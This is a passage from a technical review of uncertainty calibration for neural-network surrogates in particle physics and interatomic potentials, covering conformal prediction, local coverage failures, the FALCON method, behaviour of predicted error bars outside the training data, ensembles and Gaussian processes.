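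The basic method ignores σ(x) and gives every prediction an interval of the same width. Scaled conformal prediction sorts the absolute pulls, |y − μ|/σ, takes a number q from the sorted list, and returns the interval μ(x) ± qσ(x). Its average guarantee is the same as the basic method's. Variance scaling also multiplies every σ by one number, but that number is the root mean square of the pulls. Taking q from the sorted pulls gives the right average coverage even when the errors aren't Gaussian. Each confidence level needs its own q.

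Cook, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PMM-IMSRG emulator for the nuclear equation of state with quantified uncertainties*, used the scaled version for a surrogate that predicts the energy of nuclear matter. They replaced the learned σ with a score that combines how sensitive the prediction is to the surrogate's parameters and to the inputs, and how far the input lies from the training data. For confidence levels above 10%, coverage on test data was at most 3.45 percentage points too high and 0.55 too low.

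The training data contained only the smaller and less converged calculations, but the calibration and test data both covered the full range. Conformal prediction allows this because only the calibration and test points have to be exchangeable. Covering the full range in calibration meant that some of the most computationally demanding simulations had to be used there instead of in training.

A conformal interval for one output does not directly give an interval for quantities calculated from several outputs. To get intervals for derived quantities such as the stiffness of nuclear matter, Cook and colleagues assumed that the surrogate's energy predictions are smooth, and they acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee. *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024) describes a simple alternative for ensembles, which applies the calibration factor to each member's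 deviation from the average prediction instead of to σ. The user can then calculate the derived quantity once per member and use the spread of the results as its error bar.

*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) takes a similar approach for silicon. It fits one scale to held-out forces and propagates the resulting distribution over the model's coefficients to 21 derived properties.

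### Why nobody can guarantee exact local coverage

Exact local coverage is impossible for any useful method that assumes nothing about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the proof by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method has at least 90% coverage at almost every input, for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals must have infinite expected width at almost every input that never recurs exactly. With continuous inputs, the outputs in a tiny neighbourhood of an input could be completely different from those just outside it, and a finite dataset would almost certainly have no points there to reveal the difference. An interval with guaranteed coverage for every possible distribution therefore has to allow for any output.

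Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of the population, without naming the groups in advance. Running conformal prediction at 99.5% is enough to meet it. At most 0.5% of all intervals then miss, so even if every miss falls inside one group with 10% of the points, only 5% of that group's intervals miss. The drawback is that every point gets a 99.5% interval, which is wider than a 95% one. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that meets the requirement for every distribution can do substantially better.

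Per-bin (Mondrian) conformal prediction can still guarantee average coverage within each bin if the user fixes the bins beforehand. It divides the inputs into these bins and runs the split method separately in each. But each bin needs its own calibration points. If 5,000 calibration points are distributed according to the collision rate and a high-energy bin receives 0.1% of collisions, that bin gets about five points, too few for a finite 90% interval.

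Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, such as all balls in the input space that contain enough points. Each input gets the widest interval that any of its groups requires. Their theorem guarantees usefully narrow intervals only if the collection of groups has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension much smaller than δn/log²n, where n is the number of calibration points and δ is the smallest group's share of the population. This dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For balls in a five-dimensional input space it is 6. With 5,000 calibration points and δ = 10%, δn/log²n is only about 7, so the condition is not met.

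Any stronger result needs assumptions about the data, usually that the distribution of errors changes smoothly with x, so that nearby calibration points are informative about the errors at x. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) splits the remaining coverage error mainly into a bias, because the neighbours are not exactly at x, and a sampling error, because the number of neighbours is limited. Shrinking the neighbourhood reduces the bias but increases the sampling error, since halving the radius in five dimensions leaves only about one neighbour in 32. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption over most of an amplitude's phase space but a poor one close to a threshold.

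*Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), which proposes conformal prediction as a calibration standard for particle physics, covers the same impossibility results. Because of these results, researchers should measure local coverage in practice.

### A test on Z bosons and gluons

Dubey and colleagues measured this in 2026 for two collider processes. In both, a quark and an antiquark collide and produce a Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak force, along with one gluon (Zg) or two (Zgg). The leading-order amplitudes take little time to calculate, so the researchers could use a far larger test set than would be practical for a surrogate of an hour-long calculation.

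They generated 300,000 points in proportion to the collision rate, and used 200,000 for training and 100,000 for validation. They used another 5,000 points for calibration and 600,000 for testing. The only two inputs for a Zg collision are the combined mass of the Z and the gluon and a scattering angle.

One network had the usual two outputs and the Gaussian loss. Another used quantile regression, which learns the edges of the intervals directly and assumes no error distribution. For the 84th percentile, the loss is 0.84 per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 0.16 when it is too high, so the average loss is lowest when 84% of the true values lie below the prediction. This second network learned the median and 24 symmetric pairs of quantiles at once.

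With 5%, 2% or 1% Gaussian noise added to the training amplitudes, the average coverage of both networks was correct at every confidence level. Without noise, typical relative errors were around 10⁻⁵, and the Gaussian network was clearly underconfident on average because outliers and heavy tails had inflated its σ. Quantile regression was close to the target except at confidence levels below 30%, where its coverage levelled off at about 10% because the network learned slightly inconsistent values for neighbouring quantiles. Every conformal correction made the average coverage correct.

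Calibration of the nominal 68% intervals was much worse locally. With noise, coverage was close to the target up to a combined mass of about 400 GeV and roughly five percentage points too low above it. The shortfall grew as the noise shrank. Without noise, the Gaussian network's intervals essentially always contained the truth below about 200 GeV, at all angles. Coverage was near the target at moderate masses but fell below 50% at some angles above 600 GeV. It was steadier where the gluon flies almost along the beam, because more training points lie there.

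The same pattern as in the opening example, with larger miscalibration in both directions, explains why the global conformal correction made the high-mass tail worse. Most calibration points have low masses, where the error bars were too wide, so the correction shrank every interval, including those in the tail that were already too narrow. Suppose 90% of points are in a region with 80% coverage and 10% are in a region with 50%, so that average coverage is 77%. With Gaussian errors, multiplying every σ by 0.83 brings the average down to the 68% target. Coverage in the larger region falls to 71%, close to the target, but coverage in the smaller region falls from 50% to 42%.

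Scaling by σ did not help, because q is still one number that the low-mass points determine. Quantile regression did well at low masses, but its coverage became erratic in the tail and eventually dropped almost to zero. The conformal correction, which moves both edges of every interval by the same amount, did not change that pattern.

### Correcting the error bars locally

Dubey and colleagues then introduced FALCON, short for field-adapted local conformal prediction. It avoids the shortage of calibration points in the tail by running new simulations there:

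1. Choose ten windows, evenly spaced in the combined mass and each 69 GeV wide.
2. Calculate 100 new amplitudes in each window and find the conformal q for that window alone.
3. Interpolate linearly between the ten values to get a correction q(x) at every mass.
4. Divide each calibration pull by q(x), and run ordinary conformal prediction on the results with the 5,000 calibration points.

The final step restores the average guarantee because only the windows' 1,000 points determine q(x), so the calibration points remain exchangeable with new ones. The local improvement is not guaranteed and relies on the errors varying smoothly between windows. For quantile regression, the method adds and subtracts the correction instead of multiplying and dividing by it.

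FALCON brought the 68% intervals close to 68% coverage across the whole mass range, except where too few test points remained to measure it. It also worked for confidence levels from 10% to 90%, although coverage fluctuated by about 10 percentage points around 800 GeV. One hundred points per window were enough, and using more did not help. With ten points per window, coverage was still correct on average but fluctuated locally.

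The windows cover all angles at once, so the method cannot correct faults that depend on the angle. On the full two-dimensional map, an overconfident patch that came from the quantile network remained between 150 and 300 GeV over part of the angular range. Above about 500 GeV and away from the beam direction, most cells were underconfident. The "near-nominal coverage" in the mass is therefore an average over angles. Eleven windows placed in the plane of mass and angle performed worse, and coverage fell above 1,100 GeV, where there was no window.

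A further test reused the gg → γγg experiments' threshold noise, which rises steeply towards 200 GeV. The windows nearest 200 GeV were at about 132 and 247 GeV. When the noise spike was broad enough to reach them, FALCON kept coverage at 68%. When the noise was 10 or 100 times weaker, the spike was undetectable in both windows and coverage at 200 GeV fell to about 40%. Ordinary split conformal prediction gave only 27% coverage there at every noise level. The predictions there were biased because the Gaussian loss has unequal gradients.

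The networks for Zgg, which has five inputs, were almost ten times less accurate than those for Zg, but the Gaussian network was better calibrated. It was still underconfident at low masses, and its coverage in the tail stabilized between 50% and 60%. Quantile regression's coverage fell below 20% in the tail. The global conformal corrections again shrank the intervals and lowered coverage everywhere. With FALCON, coverage exceeded the target by less than 10 percentage points over most of the range, and the version that starts from the Gaussian network followed the targets more closely.

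These are good results for a method that needs only 1,000 extra simulations. But Dubey and colleagues report the Zgg coverage only as a function of the combined mass, so its dependence on the other four inputs is unchecked. They also expect the number of windows to limit the method in higher dimensions. For an amplitude that takes an hour per point, the 1,000 window points and 5,000 calibration points would take 250 days if run one after another.

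Choosing the windows also requires knowing which variable the faults depend on. In *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, Bahl and colleagues looked for this by running a clustering algorithm on the points with the largest errors. For the one-loop amplitude of two gluons producing a top pair and a Higgs boson, about 88% of these points lay in two clusters, where a top quark travels along the beam in one direction or the other. The clusters appeared as the two diagonals in a plot of two angles, so windows in either angle alone would have missed them.

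### Why errors are less Gaussian in low dimensions

The Gaussian loss assumes Gaussian errors, and the Zg network broke that assumption badly at low masses. Bahl and colleagues attribute such failures to the small number of inputs. Their argument starts with a network that learns the sum of n coordinates, each drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If the network gets coordinate i wrong by εᵢ, its total error is

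f_NN(x) − f(x) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

If the εᵢ are independent, their sum becomes more Gaussian as n grows, by the central limit theorem. For example, suppose each εᵢ follows a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. A single error then lies within one standard deviation 76% of the time, while the sum of five does so about 70% of the time, close to the Gaussian 68%.

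Bahl and colleagues trained small networks on this problem with up to five coordinates and 100,000 points. The error bars were too wide with few coordinates. With more coordinates, the pulls approached a Gaussian of width 1, but their tails remained too heavy.

They then tested amplitudes for a Z boson with one to four gluons, which have 2, 5, 8 and 11 inputs, using 70,000 training points for each. The pulls again became more Gaussian as the number of gluons increased. The error bars were too wide with one gluon and slightly too narrow with two or more.

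The theorem needs independent errors, and a network's errors may not split into independent parts, so the argument is a plausible explanation but not a proof. In the amplitude test, accuracy also fell as the number of gluons rose, so the dimension was not the only thing that changed. In the Zg study, the same network with the same two inputs had pulls that were far from Gaussian between 113 and 152 GeV but nearly Gaussian, apart from the tails, between 343 and 381 GeV. The number of inputs cannot explain that difference.

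If the errors are not Gaussian, the loss can use another distribution. Bahl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Student's t-distribution, which adds a third output ν(x), the number of degrees of freedom. A large ν gives a Gaussian, and ν = 1 gives a Cauchy distribution. The variance is infinite when ν is 2 or less, which makes the width of the pulls unusable as a test, so Bahl and colleagues compared coverage instead.

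| Target | Number of inputs | Error bars with the Gaussian loss | Effect of the Student's t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coordinates | 1 to 5 | Too wide with few inputs | Better, mainly with few inputs |
| Z boson with 1 to 4 gluons | 2 to 11 | Too wide with one gluon, then slightly too narrow | No benefit |
| Higgs pair, leading order | 2 | Too wide | No benefit |
| Higgs pair, two loops | 2 | Poor coverage, heavy tails | Almost perfect coverage |
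| Top pair and Higgs from gluons, leading order | 5 | About right | No benefit |
| Top pair and Higgs from gluons, one loop | 5 | Too wide | Reliable coverage, with extra training points in inaccurate regions |

The number of inputs does not predict where the t-distribution helps. For both Higgs-pair production and production of a top pair with a Higgs boson, it helped with the higher-order amplitude but not the lower-order one, although the two amplitudes have the same inputs. The two-loop Higgs-pair dataset had only 6,320 points in total, compared with 80,000 training points at leading order. Nearly all of its learned ν values lay between 1 and 10, so the fitted distributions had heavy tails. The shape of the error distribution evidently depends on the difficulty of the target and perhaps the amount of data, as well as on the number of inputs.

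Bahl and colleagues interpret the almost perfect two-loop coverage as excellent calibration all over phase space. But that coverage is an average over the test set, and the opening example shows that such an average can hide a badly calibrated region. They also looked for patterns in the accuracy across phase space and found nothing significant. This makes a badly calibrated region less likely, but they checked the predictions, not the error bars.

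### Recalibrating an interatomic potential

Simulations of materials and molecules have the same problem in far more dimensions. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. It usually replaces density functional theory, a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. MACE-MP-0 is a neural potential that covers many kinds of material. The input for each atom is its environment, the types and positions of its neighbours. No short list of variables describes that environment well enough to place ten windows.

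Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, started from an existing uncertainty estimate for MACE-MP-0 that needs no retraining. It measures how much the training loss would rise if someone forced a particular prediction to change. Where the loss would barely rise, the data hardly constrain the prediction, so the uncertainty is large. They compared three ways of recalibrating this σ on the force errors:

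- Scaled conformal prediction multiplies σ by one number for all atoms.
- Class-based conformal prediction sorts the atoms' environments into groups and uses one number per group.
- Their flexible method trains a small network that reads the potential's internal description of each environment and returns a factor for that atom.

For lithium chloride, they calibrated on a random 10% of the configurations. They scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual force error, which is 1 if the two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated. The original σ and the version scaled by one global number both scored 0.386, because multiplying every σ by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Using four groups of atoms raised the score to 0.420, and the flexible method raised it to 0.589.

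The extra calculation added 0.02% to the evaluation time and needed little calibration data, since every configuration supplies as many force errors as it has atoms. On a set of molecules, performance levelled off after roughly 25 to 50 calibration configurations. The calculation also improved the ranking on catalyst surfaces that contained platinum, an element missing from the calibration set.

The gains were modest on two large public datasets, MPtraj (on which MACE-MP-0 was trained) and MATPES, but flexible recalibration did no harm there. Ho and colleagues explain that the calibration and test data in these datasets were very similar, so the original σ was already reasonable.

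The method gives up the coverage guarantee. It trains the factor to match the scaled σ to the actual error as closely as possible, with more weight on large errors. If all the weights were equal, the best factor would make the scaled σ equal to the median error for each kind of environment, so half of the errors would exceed it. The result is a local estimate of the typical error. Turning it into a 68% or 90% interval would take a further step, which could be an ordinary conformal step with a separate calibration set, as in FALCON.

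A better ranking also does not establish correct local coverage. The uncertainties could rank the errors perfectly and still be half the right size everywhere. Ho and colleagues checked coverage on the molecules and found that the flexible method's bands contained a larger share of the errors than the other methods' bands did. This extra coverage does not necessarily make the bands more accurate in each type of environment.

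A flexible correction can also remove information from the original error bars. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) reports an ensemble whose uncertainty for a perfect crystal of nickel and aluminium grew by an order of magnitude as the number of simulated atoms increased. A trained correction removed most of this trend. But it also lowered the uncertainty for crystals with a missing atom, which were absent from the potential's training data, and lowered it more in larger systems. The gap in uncertainty between the perfect and defective crystals had been roughly constant before the correction, and afterwards it narrowed steadily as the number of atoms grew.

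## What happens to the predicted standard deviation outside the training data?

The training loss does not determine the predicted standard deviation outside the training data, because it averages only over training points. The standard deviation the network predicts elsewhere depends on its architecture and on weights fitted to the training points.

The predicted standard deviation, σ, may not rise outside the training data, even where the predictions are poor. In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) drew 500 points between 0 and 10 from the curve x·sin(x), with noise that grew with x, and trained one network for the mean and another for the variance. The predicted mean followed the curve almost perfectly inside that range and poorly outside it, but σ did not increase outside it.

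Their explanation is that σ(x) depends on errors at neighbouring training points. Far from the data there are no neighbours, so every value of σ is equally compatible with the training set. Ideally the error bar would be very wide there, but the loss does not penalise a narrow one.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a kink. A network built from these units computes a function with many straight pieces but a finite number of kinks. For example, a network with one input and one hidden layer of 64 units has at most 64 kinks.

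Along any ray from the origin, the input is t·v for a fixed direction v and an increasing t. Beyond the last kink, the output is a + bt, where a and b are constants. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) includes a lemma to this effect. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved the same limit for ReLU networks of any depth. They also proved that a network with tanh units, which level off at −1 and +1, tends to a constant along every ray.

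These results matter because the straight line begins almost at the edge of the training data, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. When they fitted linear regressions to ReLU predictions outside the training range, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, the slope approaches its final value with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

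A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate a linear target. Xu and colleagues showed that this also requires training data in every direction from the origin, and errors were much larger when they restricted some inputs to one sign. Similarly, the σ output could extrapolate correctly if the network's error followed a suitably simple curve beyond the data, but there is no general reason for it to do so.

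A network of GELU units can grow without limit in both directions, even though GELU, a smoothed ReLU, is flat on one side and nearly linear on the other. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a GELU network with 64 units on x² between −3 and 3. It grew in both directions because 34 units had positive input weights and grew as x increased, while the other 30 had negative weights and grew as x decreased. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Across different widths and random starts, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew on both sides.

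The sigmoid function levels off at both ends, as tanh does. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. It had learned the value 9 at the edge of the data, so the heights of the plateaus had no simple connection to the training outputs.

### From a straight line to an error bar

A standard deviation has to be positive, so a network usually produces an unrestricted number z and converts it. If z is log σ, then a straight line a + bt becomes

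σ = e^a · e^(bt)

which grows exponentially if b is positive and shrinks exponentially if b is negative. The rate b comes from the way log σ varied near the edge of the data, and no distant point has ever constrained it. If the fit happens to improve slightly towards the edge, b can be negative, and σ then shrinks just where the errors start to grow.

Another common conversion is softplus, σ = log(1 + e^z). When z is large and positive, σ is close to z, so it grows only linearly. When z is large and negative, σ is close to e^z, so it still shrinks exponentially. A minimum σ, if the programmer has set one, stops the shrinking.

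Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, have a related problem. They compute one score per category and turn the differences between scores into probabilities. If the scores follow straight lines with different slopes, their differences grow with distance from the training data, and the probability of the leading category approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU classifiers almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the data.

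Layer normalization, which rescales the activations of a layer to a standard mean and spread, stops the growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps the expected output bounded for every input, whereas without it the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. They also trained networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The networks without layer normalization continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while those with it quickly levelled off.

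The proof covers networks trained on squared error, but a similar bound probably holds for the σ output. The table gives the typical behaviour far from the data.

| Network | μ | σ, if the network outputs log σ | σ, with softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU | Straight line | Grows or shrinks exponentially | Grows linearly or shrinks exponentially |
| Tanh or sigmoid | Constant | Constant | Constant |
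| ReLU with layer normalization | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |

Bounded outputs prevent absurd predictions, but they don't make the error bars accurate. If the true function grows without limit while μ and σ level off, the pull also grows without limit.

### The parabola, worked through

Suppose the slow simulation computes x², and a ReLU network learns it almost perfectly between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.01. Beyond x = 1 the network continues along the tangent, 1 + 2(x − 1). The error is

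x² − [1 + 2(x − 1)] = (x − 1)²

If σ stays at 0.01, the error is 1σ at x = 1.1, 25σ at x = 1.5 and 100σ at x = 2. The table compares this with three other ways σ could continue. In the two exponential cases, 0.01 is multiplied by e^(2(x−1)) or e^(−2(x−1)). In the linear case, σ increases by 0.1 per unit of distance.

| | x = 1.1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
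| Error in units of σ, σ constant | 1 | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| σ growing linearly | 0.5 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 19 | 39 |
| σ growing exponentially | 0.8 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| σ shrinking exponentially | 1.2 | 68 | 739 | 21,800 | 4.8 million |

Exponential growth at this rate is a fairly generous assumption, since σ grows 7.4-fold over a distance equal to the training range. The error is still 13.5σ at x = 2, where the pull peaks. Beyond that point σ grows faster than the error, and by x = 5 it is about 30, while the true value is 25. The error bar is therefore far too narrow at moderate distances, matches the error near x = 4.6 by coincidence, and is too wide to be useful at large distances.

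The linear σ stays smaller than the error, because the error grows as the square of the distance. Some of these results would reverse with a different target. If the true function were a straight line beyond x = 1, the predicted mean would be nearly exact and the growing error bars would be too wide.

### Networks that fall back to a constant

Networks with many inputs often extrapolate differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on images and text and then gave them increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated handwritten digits or noisier photographs. The predictions drifted towards a constant that was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input.

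For the Gaussian loss, the best constant prediction sets μ to the mean of the training outputs and σ to their standard deviation. Kang and colleagues found that the predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar, so here σ moved in the right direction without any special training. The pattern was fairly consistent across eight datasets, three loss functions and two kinds of architecture, although only two of the datasets had continuous outputs. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

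They traced the drift to the network's layers. Training makes each weight matrix sensitive mainly to the few directions that matter for the training inputs. Activations from unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so the signal weakens as it passes through the later layers. The constants that each layer adds then dominate the output, and those constants alone gave nearly the best constant prediction.

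Even if the network returned completely to this constant, σ would be calibrated only if the true outputs outside the training data resembled the training outputs. Kang and colleagues assume a rough resemblance, but the parabola example violates this assumption. Its training outputs have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a network that fell back to them would predict 0.33 ± 0.30 at x = 2, where the true value is 4, or 12σ away.

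The two patterns can both hold, because the experiments moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues keeps every input within a fixed distance of the origin, so an unfamiliar input differs from the training inputs more in direction than in size. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every input doubles the output, even if the original signal was weak.

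Rocha and colleagues also explain the conflicting results by differences in architecture. They expect the predicted standard deviation to grow in regression networks with few inputs and no normalization, and to return to a constant where normalization or a bounded output prevents growth, or where the inputs are high-dimensional. They consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible, moderate value arouses less suspicion than a very large one.

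On this account, an amplitude surrogate with five inputs and no normalization should behave like the networks of Xu and colleagues at energies above its training range. An interatomic potential with a long numerical description of each atom's surroundings might instead tend to return to the constant when applied to a chemical element absent from its training data. This is only a guess, since Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when, or how far, a network will do so.

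### Why a held-out score cannot settle the matter

One simulator might compute x² everywhere, while another computes x² up to x = 1 and 2x − 1 beyond it. They agree exactly on every training point and every held-out point between 0 and 1, so no score calculated on those points can show which one produced the data. At x = 2, the ReLU network with σ = 0.01 is nearly exact for the second simulator but wrong by 100σ for the first.

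Recalibration has the same limitation, because it relies on the same held-out points. If the held-out pulls are Gaussian with width 1, variance scaling leaves σ unchanged. Split conformal prediction gives a 90% interval of about ±0.016 at every input, and the true parabola leaves that interval at x ≈ 1.13.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows the same ambiguity in trained networks. Two identical tanh networks learned the function sin x between −π and π, one with x as its input and the other with sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% inside the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was 156% for the network that received x and 0.3% for the other.

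The better network did well because the researchers gave it features that repeat every 2π. Those features would have been a bad choice if the data had come from a ninth-degree polynomial that closely matches the sine between −π and π. The same predictions were wrong by 99.8% when scored against that polynomial beyond π.

A neural network can extrapolate badly even with suitable features. In another test, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. They took logarithms of both input and output, which turns x² into a straight line. With these logarithms, an ordinary linear fit had an error of 3.2% and a neural network had an error of 83.3%.

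Noise makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose two candidate functions differ by ε (root mean square) over the training range, the noise has standard deviation s, and there are n data points. Aguilar and colleagues proved that any method of choosing between the candidates from those points is right, in the less favourable of the two cases, with probability at most

Φ(√n · ε / (2s))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. With ε = 0.001, s = 0.1 and 100 points, this is 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. With 10,000 points it is 69%, and with a million it is practically 100%.

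More data inside the range can therefore separate candidates only if they differ there, even slightly. For a noise-free simulator, the candidates that matter are identical there. Points just outside the range are much more informative, and Aguilar and colleagues recommend using some to choose between candidates. In the parabola example, one extra simulation at x = 1.3 would reveal a 9σ error. Retraining with that point would extend the range, but the same ambiguity would recur beyond the new edge.

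### Ensembles that are wrong together

The spread of an ensemble's predictions can understate the error outside the training data, even though the predictions can differ more there than they do near the data. Different random starting weights mostly change the details of each network's extrapolation, not its general shape. If every member is a ReLU network trained on points from a parabola, for example, they all continue the curve as a straight line.

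Suppose the ensemble members' slopes beyond x = 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The ensemble spread at x = 2 is then 0.02, which combines with σ = 0.01 to give a total standard deviation of 0.022. The average prediction is off by 45 times this total, compared with 100 times σ alone. The spread grows in proportion to the distance beyond x = 1, but the error grows as the square of that distance.

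Rocha and colleagues compared the disagreement among an ensemble's members with the ensemble's error outside the training data. On the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin in a plane, an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks had an average error of 2.42 at distances outside the training range, and the members' disagreement was 9% of that. On sin(x² + y²), the disagreement among six networks was about 24% of their error.

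They also built an ensemble that computes r exactly and learns only how the output depends on it. At angles outside the training range, this ensemble was as accurate as before, and its spread was larger than its error. At new distances, its error was 4.88, worse than the ordinary ensemble's, and its spread was still unreliable. Some amplitude surrogates use frame-independent inputs, which should likewise protect them from a change of frame but not from a higher collision energy.

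An error that all ensemble members share adds nothing to the variance of their means, as the split of the variance showed. For this reason, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that current estimates of model uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. In their demonstration, an ensemble smoothed over a rapidly varying part of a curve. The members made similar wrong predictions, so their spread stayed low, while the learned σ was much larger than the true noise.

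That demonstration took place inside the training range, where training could at least fit σ to the shared error because the loss compares predictions with data. Outside the range there is no such comparison, so σ can't be fitted to the shared error. The spread doesn't include it either, so the total error bar can leave it out entirely.

The spread also covers only part of the model uncertainty it is meant to measure. When all members train on the same dataset, the spread comes only from randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), this randomness appears to account for the larger part of the variance, and the part due to the choice of training data is missing. Both parts together would still leave out a bias that the architecture imposes on every network, whatever the training data.

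Tangsali and colleagues likewise warn that, in engineering surrogates, highly correlated ensemble members give narrow error bars even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) measures this agreement in networks that pass information along the links of a graph. Independently trained members made very similar predictions, even on shifted inputs where errors grew, and the ensemble improved the log-likelihood on those inputs by less than 3%.

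A repulsive ensemble penalizes agreement among its members, but the penalty compares their outputs on batches of points. If those are training points, it doesn't directly push the members' predictions apart anywhere else. Results vary in practice. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests that a collapse in the spread of predictions may explain why errors are underestimated in extreme extrapolation.

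On the other hand, *PINNferring the Hubble Function with Uncertainties* (2024) reports that both a heteroscedastic loss and a repulsive ensemble gave error bars that widened towards a region without data and were conservative. Those networks also learned from a differential equation that the solution must satisfy, which a surrogate trained only on simulator outputs does not have.

### A Gaussian process states its assumption

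A Gaussian process is an older method that also predicts a mean and a standard deviation. It treats the unknown function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which is the assumed covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the typical size of the function's variation, and ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k\* the list of kernel values between the training inputs and a new input x\*, and τ² the noise variance. The predicted variance of the function at x\* is

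k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k\*

The subtracted term is the reduction in uncertainty from the data. Many multiples of ℓ beyond the data, every entry of k\* is close to zero, so the standard deviation returns to s and the prediction returns to the mean the user assumed beforehand, often zero. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends on the positions of the training inputs and not on the outputs there, so the error bar widens away from the data by design.

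A Gaussian process's predicted standard deviation is reliable outside the training data only if the kernel suits the function. With an assumed mean of 0 and standard deviation s = 1, a Gaussian process that has fully returned to its starting assumption at x = 2 predicts 0 ± 1 for the parabola. The true value is 4, which is 4σ away. A kernel that allows only quadratic functions would extrapolate the parabola almost perfectly but fail for most other functions. In either case, the user can see what the kernel assumes and dispute it.

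Neural networks have similar built-in assumptions, but they are harder to see. Ziomek and colleagues build on an earlier result that the expected output of an infinitely wide network, after training on squared error, equals the mean prediction of a Gaussian process. The network's architecture determines the kernel, so choosing ReLU units for their accuracy also determines how the network will extrapolate.

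Detlefsen and colleagues built a network whose error bars imitate those of a Gaussian process. As a new input gets farther from the nearest of a set of points representing the training data, the network shifts its variance from the learned value to a preset one. On the x·sin(x) problem, they compared it with a Gaussian process, an ordinary heteroscedastic network, a Bayesian network, dropout and an ensemble. Theirs was the only method that followed the changing noise, did not underestimate it inside the data and gave a high variance outside. The user sets this high variance, so, like s, it does not measure the error.

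### Four methods on one toy problem

Haußmann and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a neural network with conformal prediction, a Bayesian neural network and a repulsive ensemble to a function of one input, using training data from only part of the input range. They then compared the coverage of the intervals at every nominal level and plotted the pulls, once for test points inside the training range and once for the full range.

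Inside the training range, all four methods followed the true function about equally well and had similar error bands. Their coverage was close to nominal, and their pulls were close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1. When the test also included points outside that range, the coverage of all four methods was clearly different from nominal, and the pull distributions became broader and distorted. The error bands also differed visibly between methods.

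Conformal prediction failed as expected, because its guarantee does not hold when the inputs shift. The Gaussian process also failed, because its assumptions, though clearly stated, were wrong for this curve. This was a single curve with one input, and the size of the miscalibration depends on how many extrapolated points the test includes and how far they lie from the training data. The result is good evidence that passing a held-out test does not ensure calibration outside the training data for any of these methods, but it does not show how large the failure would be for a real surrogate.

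## How is calibration tested on inputs unlike the training data, and what have the tests found?

Researchers leave some kinds of input out of the training data, run both the simulator and the network on them, and compare the network's errors with its error bars. In most of these tests, the error bars widened as the inputs got further from the training data. But where researchers tested far enough from the training data, the errors grew faster than the error bars, and in some cases the error bars shrank again while the errors kept growing.

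### Running the simulator outside the training range

Surrogates are easier to test on unfamiliar inputs than most machine-learning models, because a physicist can choose any input, run the slow simulation on it, and measure the surrogate's error. By contrast, doctors who use a model to predict how patients respond to a drug have to wait for a new kind of patient before they can test the model on one.

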